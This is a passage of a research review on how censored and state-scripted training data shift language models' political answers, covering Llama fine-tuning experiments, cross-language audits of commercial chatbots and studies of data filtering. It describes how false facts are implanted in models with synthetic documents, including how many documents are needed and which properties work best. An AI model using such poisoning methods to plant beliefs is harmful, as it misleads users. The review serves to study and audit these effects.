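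A more recent experiment, reported in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), removes one of these complications, the difference in coverage. It used 52,304 articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same model on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions. Simulated users with left-wing or right-wing profiles then argued with each copy over five turns, and other models judged whether it accepted their arguments. The study's models were generally more receptive to left-leaning users, but fine-tuning on different political text could largely remove or even reverse this preference.

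Articles on the same subjects can therefore produce quite different political behaviour in models. A censor could presumably also have an effect by rewriting articles without removing any topics. However, neither encyclopedia is state media, and a model can be receptive to a user's argument without favouring a government.

### Training Llama on scripted news

Waight and colleagues tested government text directly. They chose Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, partly because its training data contained so little Chinese. They gave separate copies continued pretraining on three bodies of Chinese text:

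- newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts;
- other articles from the same state-controlled press, which had not come from scripts;
- general web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that overlapped noticeably with their collections of state-coordinated text.

Each of the two news collections contained 41,517 articles. The researchers paired every scripted article with an unscripted one of similar length and topic from the same year. They matched the web pages only by length.

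Training ran for 1,000 steps, each with 64 examples of up to 512 tokens. The total was 64,000 examples and at most 33 million tokens, compared with the roughly 2 trillion tokens Meta had used. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 examples, then gave every copy and the original model the same post-training on 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English.

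They then asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China. For each question, GPT-4o compared the answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. A model that had not changed should win about half of these comparisons. After training on just 6,400 examples of scripted news, a model won almost 80%. The other two corpora also made the answers more favourable, and unscripted state news had a larger effect than general web text.

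Answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" give an idea of the size of the change:

| Model | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| Original | China is an autocratic country with power concentrated in the central government. |
| Trained on scripted news | China is not autocratic. Its socialist system is a form of democracy that fully reflects "people's democracy". |
| Trained on unscripted state news | China is not autocratic. It is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system. |
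| Trained on general web text | China is an autocratic state with a unitary political system, and the Communist Party leads its government. |

Some questions separated the models less clearly. When asked whether local elections in China are fair and just, the original model answered that they were "to a certain extent". The model trained on scripted news answered that they were, with praise for the government's strict oversight. The model trained on web text gave an answer that was about as flattering and wrongly added that China has a multi-party system. The model trained on unscripted state news gave the most critical answer of the three, mentioning unfair rules and government influence over the results.

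The 80% figure counts how often an answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer phrase counts the same as a reversal. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each answer separately as positive or not, and scripted news again had the largest effect. The 144 questions come from only about 20 templates, such as "Is [leader] a dictator?", so they provide less evidence than unrelated questions would. But answers about other countries changed much less, which suggests the model had not simply become more complimentary about governments in general.

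### What the comparisons isolate

The matched articles are also in Chinese, come from the same newspapers and years as the scripted ones, and cover similar topics. Comparing models trained on each set therefore partly rules out the possibility that the change came from training on more Chinese, on newspapers, or on any text about Chinese politics. The extra favourability of the model trained on scripted news is probably due to something about the scripted articles themselves.

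The matching is approximate, though. It uses topics as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics", so the scripted articles might mention national leaders more often than their matches. The researchers also dropped 6,034 scripted articles, 12.7% of the total, because they found no match for them.

Repetition may also be part of the explanation. The researchers removed duplicates before matching, but near-copies remained. Of the 41,517 scripted articles, 6,499 came from scripts that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. These formed 1,788 groups, with an average of between three and four versions of each text. The unscripted articles presumably repeated each other less. Official wording might therefore have a larger effect partly because the model was trained on several slightly different versions of it. Krestnikov's results with mathematics problems also suggest that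 models readily learn errors that are consistent with one another. Outside the laboratory, official content and repetition occur together, because scripts are meant to be printed by many newspapers.

The unscripted articles also come from state-controlled newspapers, so comparing the two kinds of news underestimates the total effect of state control. Measuring the total effect would require another group of models trained on matched Chinese-language news from places with a free press, such as Taiwan.

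Such a group would also help explain why general web text made the model more favourable. Waight and colleagues report this result but did not test its cause. There are at least three possibilities:

- Most Chinese web text comes from a censored internet. Removing pages that copy official articles doesn't restore the criticism that censors deleted or that people were afraid to write.
- Text in Chinese may be warmer towards China for reasons that have nothing to do with the state. The researchers themselves raise this possibility when they discuss differences between Chinese and English answers.
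- The original model had seen so little Chinese that it may have relied on its English training text to answer Chinese questions. Almost any Chinese text might weaken that reliance.

Training on web pages from Taiwan would help separate the first two explanations. Training on Chinese pages about cooking or football would test the third. If the cooking or football pages also made the answers more favourable, the political content of the web text could not fully explain the shift.

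### Spillover into other languages

The researchers also asked the questions about China in other languages. Training on scripted news in Simplified Chinese made the model's answers more favourable in Traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. The effect was smaller in languages such as Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones.

Waight and colleagues attribute this pattern to shared tokens. Traditional Chinese and Japanese use many of the same characters as Simplified Chinese, so training on one changes how the model handles the others, while Korean shares fewer characters. The result for Vietnamese fits this explanation rather well, because the language has borrowed many words from Chinese but uses the Latin alphabet.

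The language of the training text doesn't always predict which way a model's answers shift. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four models built on the same base but fine-tuned for different language communities. They asked about ten disputed wartime narratives, including Russia's claims about Crimea and its denial of atrocities at Bucha. When they asked in Russian, the model tuned for Ukrainian speakers was the least resistant to Russian disinformation, and the one tuned for Russian speakers rejected it most strongly.

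This result is consistent with the Llama experiment, since the developers had adapted these models to languages and not to state media. It is evidence against the assumption that text in a country's language makes a model agree with that country's government. The text's content and the model's earlier training must also matter.

### Replications and post-training

Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model with 8 billion weights, and reached the same conclusions about scripted news and spillover into other languages. Reducing the number of weights that LoRA trained also made little difference. The finding is therefore not limited to one version of Llama, though both models come from Meta and are very small by current standards.

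Post-training had more influence. When the researchers translated the instructions and answers into Chinese, the gap between the original model and the further-trained ones narrowed for all three corpora. Commercial developers give their models far more post-training, in many languages, so the English-only experiment may exaggerate the effect users would see. But the original model also received the Chinese instructions, so the gap could have narrowed because the further-trained models became less favourable or because the original became more so. A head-to-head comparison can't show which happened.

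*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) found that post-training also reduced gender bias without removing it. The researchers counted words for men and women near the names of 220 occupations in Dolma, the public corpus behind an early version of OLMo. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with words for women. OLMo's base model reproduced the imbalance and slightly increased it, while two versions with post-training showed less of it but kept many of the stereotypes. The researchers studied only one corpus, so their evidence is correlational, but it gives some reason to expect that political associations from pretraining can also survive post-training.

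### Text added last and text mixed in

The Llama models were trained on the scripted news at the end of their pretraining. The timing matters because each training step changes weights set by earlier steps, so a model can lose some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Models are also more likely to memorise phrases that appear late in training. In a commercial model's pretraining, state media is mixed with other text throughout, and later documents can weaken the influence of state media.

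The scripted news also made up every example in that stage of training, whereas text matching the state-coordinated collections makes up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Gu and colleagues found that a small model may learn nothing from material that makes up too small a share of its training data. But CulturaX contains 3.1 million matching documents in total, about 75 times as many as the experiment's 41,517 scripted articles.

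The experiment used the articles late in training and in high concentration, which probably made each one more influential than it would be in ordinary pretraining. It is therefore hard to say how strongly the same text would affect a commercial model. Waight and colleagues describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training.

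The most direct test would be to pretrain large models on corpora that differ only in their share of state text, but the researchers say this would be prohibitively expensive. A developer who already filters such text could provide part of the answer. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda before training. They filtered Russian-language pages by topic and excluded sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. This group of more than 190 websites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to influence language models than to reach human readers. Training a second model without this filtering would show how propaganda affects a model when it is mixed in from the start.

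### Adding text without deleting any

The Llama experiment tests flooding but not deletion. The researchers trained a finished model further on Chinese text and removed nothing from the corpus Meta had used. Whatever the model had learned from English-language criticism of the Chinese government could still counteract the scripted news. In the formula for q(x), they increased the official share λ but left s(x), the chance that a document survives, unchanged.

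In the invented province described earlier, flooding alone had far less effect than flooding combined with deletion. An experiment that only adds text may therefore underestimate what a government can achieve by doing both. The comparison of encyclopedias includes deletion, since Baidu Baike lacks whole entries that Wikipedia has, but the two encyclopedias also differ in authors, sources and size. To measure the effect of deletion by itself, researchers have to remove chosen documents before pretraining and compare the resulting model with one trained on the full corpus.

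## Experiments that delete topics or implant false facts

No published study seems to have trained models with and without the documents a real state deleted. Researchers would need those documents, and they rarely have them. They have instead run controlled experiments on other subjects, such as filtering hazardous biology out of pretraining data, withholding a rule of chess, and training models on false claims about cakes and gravity. None of these experiments concerned political censorship, although a few of the false claims were about political events.

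### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether developers can keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model by removing it from the training text. They had a language model pick 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of a corpus of about 410 million web documents and 9.4% of a smaller collection used at the end of pretraining. A milder version ran the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

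On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents on the subject, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. A censor who relied on keywords would presumably delete a lot of unrelated text too.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

| Test | No filter | Strictest filter | Guessing |
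|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | varies |

In the second biology test, the model never saw the four possible answers together. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each and counted the most probable as its answer. The filtered model did no better than chance. It did somewhat better on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps by using clues in the answers. Three other models could answer nearly a third of the original questions from the answer options alone. The researchers dropped those questions, but subtler clues may have remained.

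The general scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would hardly notice that a subject was missing.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, going through the papers twice for a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for about 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid one method of suppression, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged because the articles didn't supply the missing knowledge.

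A model can get information missing from its training data from the prompt. Models trained on filtered data did well on questions about a scientific abstract when the prompt included the abstract and it contained the answer. Likewise, a chatbot that had never learned of a massacre could describe it after finding a news report, as long as its search engine wasn't censored too.

The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They point out that other teams filtered toxic text from pretraining data and sometimes produced models that were easier to trick into harmful answers. If they are right, filtering may be better at removing knowledge of a particular event than at changing a model's attitude to a government. This is speculative, because it extends the researchers' own guess to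 political attitudes, which nobody in this debate was studying.

### How easily missing knowledge returns

The 305 million tokens in that test were about 0.055% of what the models had seen in pretraining. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, gave models much more of the missing text. They removed about 97% of the material on the programming language Rust from the training data of a model with 7 billion weights. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model that was equally good at predicting other text. When they resumed training on the unfiltered corpus, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

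They also trained 12 smaller models without documents about astronomy, about Rust, or in Chinese. Eleven of them closed half of the gap with between 1.9% and 7.5% of the relevant text they would have needed from scratch. A developer who discovers that a model lacks knowledge of a topic can therefore restore much of it with little text, but only if the missing text still exists, which it won't where people were too frightened to write it.

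Larger models may not fill such holes by themselves. Marosi and Antal found that a model lacking most of the examples of a skill falls further behind an unfiltered model as both improve. They cite a similar result from Rathi and Radford, who filtered medical text out of the training data for models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but retraining also required fewer resources.

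A model that once had the knowledge learns it faster than one that never did. In chess, models that had never learned a skill usually needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had lost it through further training. Someone with access to a model's weights could perhaps use this difference to tell whether a fact was suppressed or never learned. The difference was smaller, and sometimes vanished, for a grammatical skill that the removal methods had not fully erased.

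Censors often miss some documents, so it matters what a partial deletion does. Marosi and Antal derived a formula for this, using odds, which are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one:

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

Here f is the fraction of the relevant examples that the model learns from, so a model has odds(1) if it learns from all of them and odds(0) if it learns from none. The comparison assumes that the models predict everything else equally well.

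Suppose a model with the full record answers a question correctly 90% of the time (odds of 9), a model with no record does so 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), and the odds fall linearly with the share of the record deleted. Deleting half of the record then gives odds of 4.625, or 82% correct. Deleting 90% gives 53% correct, and deleting 99% gives 25%. A censor would have to delete nearly all of the record to bring accuracy close to 20%.

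The formula, without any adjustment to fit the data, made good predictions for one chess skill and for the capitals of countries, but it did less well for several other skills. It has no threshold like the one Gu and colleagues found in small models. It also covers only missing examples, and a government that published a false answer as well would push the odds down further.

### Inferring what the text leaves out

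Deleting a passage from the training data doesn't always prevent a model from producing it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) removed passages that models had memorised, then trained new models on the remaining data. The new models could still complete a fraction of the deleted passages word for word. With stricter filters, the passages they could still complete were mostly simple patterns that a model could continue from its general knowledge.

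A model can also partly learn a rule from text that never shows the rule in use. In chess, a player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must deal with the threat immediately. Marosi and Antal trained models on games in which no check occurs, then showed them the first check of a new game. Among the legal replies, these models gave the top rank to the one the player chose in 65% to 68% of games, almost as often as models trained on all kinds of games (68% to 71%).

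The models that had never seen a check were worse at telling which moves were legal. They were tested on pairs of positions in which a piece had the same two candidate moves, but each move was legal in only one of the positions. They preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% to 78% of pairs, depending on their size, compared with 93% to 97% for the other models. From the rest of the games, they had learned what a sensible move looks like, but only part of the missing rule. Chess is also a favourable case for inferring what was removed, because the same rules apply in every game, whereas a country's history up to May 1989 doesn't determine what happened in June.

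In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on inferring a missing fact, testing whether a model could work out censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training text. They gave five cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, on 25,225 short examples, about 5,000 per city. Each example gave only the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one.

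One of these distances puts City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney, so it could be anywhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows the possibilities to at most two points, and a third usually decides between them. No single example identified the city, because all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

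Afterwards, they asked the model which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model couldn't write out any reasoning. Across ten training runs with different code names, the model consistently gave the right answers for a city more often than it gave those same answers for the other coded cities. Its estimates of distances to new faraway cities were wrong by 283 km on average. It did worse on cities within 2,000 km, probably because it had never practised giving such short distances.

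Treutlein and colleagues also had the models infer a coin's bias from individual flips, and mathematical functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. The models failed to learn some of the functions, and the researchers call the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given.

The city task is easier than recovering a censored event in two ways. First, the model had already learned about Paris and only had to connect it to a new label, whereas a model trained without any account of a massacre has nothing to connect the clues to. Second, the model was given thousands of clues that agreed with one another apart from some noise. A censored event would leave far fewer clues, often alongside an official story that contradicts them.

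Later experiments extended this kind of inference to other tasks. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to make risky choices and could then report that they themselves were risky, although no training example had called them risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines whether models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later.

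*Physics of Language Models* (2026) also reports evidence of a limit on silent reasoning. The test prompt gave three people's birth years and stated three times that one person was born in the same year as another. The models then had to give a birth year immediately, which required two steps of reasoning. Even models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, didn't reliably beat random guessing, although larger models may do better.

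That test is only indirect evidence about censorship, since the facts were in the prompt and the model couldn't write out its steps. Current chatbots usually can write out their steps, so one might work out that something had happened from several clues that survived censorship, such as a sudden curfew and an official's unexplained dismissal. But somebody would have to ask, and the model would first have to recall the right clues.

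### Implanting false facts

A censor can delete one account of an event and supply another. Slocum and colleagues, whose cake experiment appeared earlier, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them by plausibility. They then used the same tests to check whether the model believed each claim.

In a stricter version of the probe test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model. They then trained probes to distinguish false claims from true ones and tested each probe on a claim left out of its training.

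| Kind of false claim | Example | When challenged | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Mostly kept | Missed all |
| Event before the training data ends | A golfer turned down a move to a rival league | Mostly kept | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept | Detected |
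| Obvious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Some abandoned | Detected |

The probe results don't prove that the model internally disbelieved the claims in the last two rows. The researchers point out that a probe could be detecting some side effect of the training documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

Other ways of implanting a claim worked less well. When researchers directly edited the weights that link two concepts, the model didn't apply the implanted claim consistently. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that models trained to accept facts from the prompt abandoned them more easily under pressure than models trained on documents did.

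More thinking didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues told a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to be critical and gave it up to 1,200 tokens to think. It changed its position in no more than about 10% of its attempts. They suspect that training for reasoning does little to reward models for questioning what they already believe. Models could start to do so more often if developers rewarded it.

Several details of the method bear on propaganda:

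- **Quantity.** Belief usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Repeating a smaller set also worked for the more plausible claims.
- **Consistency.** Documents that stated the claim directly and agreed with one another worked best. Making them look more realistic mattered much less.
- **Variety.** Paraphrases of one text taught the model to repeat a claim when asked, but varied documents made it much more likely to use the claim in related reasoning.
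- **Source.** Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody made little difference.
- **Warnings.** A notice at the top of every document, stating that it was false and meant to mislead language models, weakened belief only in the obvious falsehoods.
- **Language.** The documents were in English, but the model asserted the claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

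State scripts are consistent but perhaps not varied. Dozens of newspapers printing nearly the same article resemble the paraphrases, so they might teach a model to repeat the official line without reasoning from it. Commentators, schoolteachers and textbooks that adopt the line would add variety. The result on warnings also suggests that labelling a page as state media would do little to stop a model from learning its claims.

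The result on sources needs caution, because *Out-of-Context Abduction* cites experiments in which models did learn more from reliable sources after training on other data that agreed with those sources and contradicted the unreliable ones. A censored corpus might reverse this effect, so that models learn more from an official source that is wrong, because deletion removes the evidence against it.

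O'Brien and colleagues also tried to implant false information, with much less success. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to make them wrong, then mixed these into the end of pretraining. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on a test of hazardous biology. The researchers suspect the papers helped the models exploit clues in the test. They also think rewriting each paper separately failed to produce a coherent false account, which fits Krestnikov's finding that models learn consistent errors more readily than inconsistent ones.

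True claims can also be easier for a model to learn than false ones. Marosi and Antal trained a model on web text, but did not train it to predict a capital's name when it followed the name of its country. Teaching it the true capitals later took only 1% to 2% of the tokens needed from scratch. Teaching it a scrambled list, with capitals assigned to the wrong countries, took 12 times as many tokens as the true list, compared with only 1.3 times as many from scratch. The model had evidently learned much about the true capitals from the rest of its training. However, its training text still contained the true names, which a censor would have removed.

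### Applying the results to political censorship

A deleted fact is most likely to stay absent from a model if it is specific, only a few documents ever contained it, and censors removed nearly all of them. The name of someone arrested at a village protest fits this description. The killings of June 1989 don't, at least for a model trained on web pages from around the world, because so many people outside China have written about them. A model can use what it learned in English to answer in another language, so a fact deleted from all Chinese text could still be available to Chinese users.

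A model is more likely to infer a deleted fact if the remaining text constrains the answer. For example, population tables might reveal a famine that no newspaper reported, because the missing people would affect many other figures, but the tables would reveal almost nothing about who gave an order to shoot. A model might also infer only part of what was deleted, such as that a minister had fallen from power, but not why.

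A false claim is most likely to displace the truth if it is plausible, thousands of varied documents repeat it consistently, and little other text contradicts it. Many political falsehoods are plausible. A claim that protesters attacked soldiers first, for example, is more like a made-up news event than a new law of gravity, and nothing in a model's general knowledge rules it out.

The laboratory experiments differ from censorship in what they delete. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents that mentioned a subject, regardless of what the documents said about it. Political censors often remove the criticism and leave the official account, so a model trained on what remains may give a confident wrong answer instead of having no answer. None of the experiments removed a true account from the pretraining data while leaving a false one in, as happens when censors combine deletion with flooding.

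The order and amount of training also differ. As in the Llama experiment with scripted news, Slocum and colleagues added their documents last and in high concentration, which probably gave each one more influence than it would have in ordinary pretraining. But their model had already learned the truth about most of the claims. Censors may have removed the truth before training, which should make false documents more effective. Nobody knows which of these two differences matters more.

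Researchers could find out with an event that is well documented outside the censors' reach. They would remove every account of the event from one copy of an open corpus and only the critical accounts from another, then train a model on each copy and on the original. This would be expensive but feasible. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000, and each full run took about five days on 128 GPUs.

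## Audits of widely used Western models

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude on a different corpus, so researchers study these models by asking the same question in two languages and comparing the answers. For example, ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Waight and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China isn't generally considered one, but in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'".

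Models draw more heavily on training text in the language of the prompt. If censorship and official scripts have changed Chinese text about the Chinese government more than English text, a model's answers should be more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English. Differences between companies can't explain such a gap, because both answers come from the same model. But Chinese and English text differ in many ways besides censorship, and any of these could produce a gap.

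### Judging the answers blind

In the fourth of their six studies, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 open-ended questions in English and Chinese about political leaders, institutions and systems. They translated every answer into the other language, then picked at random whether to show each pair of answers in English or Chinese. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which prompt, chose the one that reflected more positively on its subject.

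The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China and 52.8% of the time on 191 questions about other subjects. The second rate is statistically no different from guessing. If the model had sounded more cheerful in Chinese on every subject, or if the translation program had made Chinese text sound warmer, both rates would have been well above 50%.

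We can roughly estimate how many of the Chinese answers were more favourable by assuming that the assistants spotted every real difference and guessed when there was none. If a share x of the Chinese answers were more favourable and the other pairs were ties, then x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.753, so x is about a half. The estimate is rough because the Chinese answer was probably less favourable in some pairs.

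The researchers then used language models as judges, which let them ask 828 questions about six countries. GPT-4o judged the answers from OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus judged those from Anthropic's. The results for China were:

| Model | Chinese answer judged more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Waight and colleagues point out that the gap was wider for each company's larger model. One possible reason is that larger models can learn from text even when it makes up a smaller share of their corpus, as Gu and colleagues found with invented biographies. But the comparison covers only two pairs of models, and GPT-4o is newer than GPT-3.5 as well as larger.

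Prompting in Chinese had no clear effect on answers about Britain and the United States, but it made several models more favourable to Russia and North Korea. In those models, the Chinese answer was rated more favourable in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, depending on the model and country. This could be because Chinese state media portray both governments favourably, though ordinary Chinese writers might do so too.

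### Real users and other countries

Researchers may write more pointed questions than ordinary users do. In their fifth study, Waight and colleagues looked at WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Among the political queries in Chinese, half were requests for a text such as a school essay or a document for work, 30% were for information or opinions, and 18.4% were for help with editing, translating or summarising.

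Researchers took 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, and asked each in both Chinese and English. All the models they tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Both versions of a prompt make the same request, so the gap isn't explained by itself by users wanting flattering answers, as someone who asks for a school essay about Xi may well do.

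The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. This matters because Turkmen text, for example, comes mostly from Turkmenistan, while many governments and free newspapers contribute to Spanish text. The researchers asked about 134 questions per country in both the national language and English, then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

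The less free a country's media, the more often the answer in the national language was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest media, the two Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. Official text unrelated to repression may have a similar effect. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities also influence models' answers, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country.

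### Results on newer models

In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues write that the companies had essentially retired the models in their paper by the end of its review, which took almost a year and a half, so the researchers repeated the analyses with newer models. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest when the paper appeared in May 2026, showed the same relationship with media freedom.

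*Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, has results for China from nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers in Chinese. This time, a panel of six models from different developers judged every pair.

The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, whose Chinese answer won only 59% of comparisons. Its English answers were also strongly favourable to China, which left little room for a difference. A small gap can therefore mean that a model is critical in both languages or flattering in both.

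To tell these apart, the researchers compared different models in the same language. *Cross-Model Audit* describes how they treated the nine models in two languages as 18 competitors and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players. It gives each competitor a strength a, such that

odds that i is judged more favourable than j = aᵢ / aⱼ

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages. It had about 40 times the strength of the average competitor, so its answer would win about 98% of comparisons with an average one.

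### One language in two scripts

Translating a question can change its meaning slightly, and models are sensitive to small changes in wording. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem by using the two scripts of written Chinese. "Tell me about Taiwan" is 告诉我关于台湾的事 in the Simplified characters of mainland China and 告訴我關於台灣的事 in the Traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The words and grammar are the same, but four of the nine characters differ. Computers encode those four characters differently, so a model receives different input for each script and may draw on different parts of its training text.

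The researchers wrote prompts of this form about 1,147 sensitive subjects: 582 keywords from lists of terms censored on the Chinese internet, 500 names from a database of political prisoners, and 65 subjects they picked by hand. For comparison, they used 491 nouns with no political meaning. They gave each prompt to seven models ten times between November 2024 and January 2025.

When asked about Tiananmen Square in Simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT described the buildings and parades and briefly mentioned "famous student protests in 1989". When asked in Traditional characters, it wrote that the authorities had used troops against the demonstrators and caused many casualties.

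To compare answers in bulk, Ahmed and colleagues built CensorshipDetector, a program that gives a Chinese text a score from 0 (uncensored) to 1 (censored). They started with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and trained it to distinguish 587,819 Baidu Baike articles from Chinese-language Wikipedia articles. It correctly classified 99.98% of the encyclopedia articles held back from training.

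That figure is weak evidence that the program detects censorship, because it could have learned each encyclopedia's house style. The researchers therefore tested it on news. It classified 2,803 of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media as censored (93%) and 1,769 of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored (87%), for an overall accuracy of 91%. This is much better evidence that the program had learned something beyond encyclopedia style. But state media and the *New York Times* also differ in style and choice of subject, so the program still may not be detecting censorship itself.

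They compared the answers in four ways, after converting all of them to Simplified characters:

- **Refusals.** They counted how often the model declined to answer. A significant difference in either direction counted as possible evidence of censorship bias.
- **Opinion.** A program scored each answer as positive, negative and neutral, and the researchers added the positive and negative scores. Less opinionated answers in Simplified characters counted as evidence.
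- **Classifier.** A higher share of Simplified answers that CensorshipDetector labelled as censored counted as evidence.
- **Embeddings.** They trained word embeddings on the answers and measured how close each subject was to 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives. Weaker associations in Simplified characters counted as evidence.

The table gives the results for prompts in Chinese. "Yes" means a p-value below 0.05 for the sensitive subjects. An asterisk means a p-value below 0.05 for the ordinary nouns.

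| Model | Refusals | Opinion | Classifier | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes, more in Simplified | Yes* | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o Mini | Yes, more in Traditional | Yes | No* | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes, more in Traditional | Yes* | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes, more in Simplified | No | Yes | No* |
| Llama 3.2 | No | No | Yes* | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, more in Traditional | Yes | No | Yes* |
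| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes*, more in Traditional | No | No | Yes* |

Every model has at least one "yes", and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven show censorship bias. The sensitive subjects passed 17 of the 28 tests and the ordinary nouns passed 8, which suggests that politics contributes to the differences. However, the study used fewer than half as many nouns as sensitive subjects, and a smaller sample produces fewer significant results even when the underlying differences are the same. The researchers also did not correct for running so many tests.

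The refusals are hard to interpret. In four of the six significant differences, refusals were more common in Traditional characters, which is odd if the Simplified text is the censored one. Sexual subjects also drew more refusals than any other category.

The Claude models had the strangest results. CensorshipDetector labelled almost none of their answers in Simplified Chinese as censored, but a substantial share of those in Traditional Chinese. Either these models don't have the bias the researchers were looking for, or the classifier was responding to something else in their answers.

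The clearest sign of a political difference is that six of the seven models were more positive about subjects such as Xi Jinping and the Communist Party in Simplified characters, and more positive about dissidents in Traditional characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception.

Ahmed and colleagues advise users to choose smaller models, which they found less affected. Their table supports that finding only for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o Mini passed fewer of the tests in Chinese than GPT-4o did, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed more than their larger counterparts.

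The researchers also wrote the prompts in English and told the models to reply in one script or the other. If only the language of the question mattered, the differences between scripts should have vanished. Six models' answers still differed in how opinionated they were, and three models' answers differed in how often the classifier flagged them, but the embeddings no longer differed for any model. The researchers conclude that the language of the question and the language of the answer both matter. This version of the test is less convincing, though, because the ordinary nouns passed 13 of the 28 tests, nearly as many as the 15 that the sensitive subjects passed. Llama 3.2 also failed 975 times to use Traditional characters as instructed, often writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet instead.

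### Other explanations for the gap

Some of the rival explanations have good controls and others have almost none.

| Possible cause | Control | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Models sound warmer in Chinese | Questions about other countries and subjects | Very little |
| Translation changes the question | One language in two scripts | Vocabulary differs between Taiwan and the mainland |
| Writers favour their own country | Countries with free media | Other differences between free and unfree countries |
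| Refusals distort the comparison | Leaving out refused questions | These may be the most sensitive ones |
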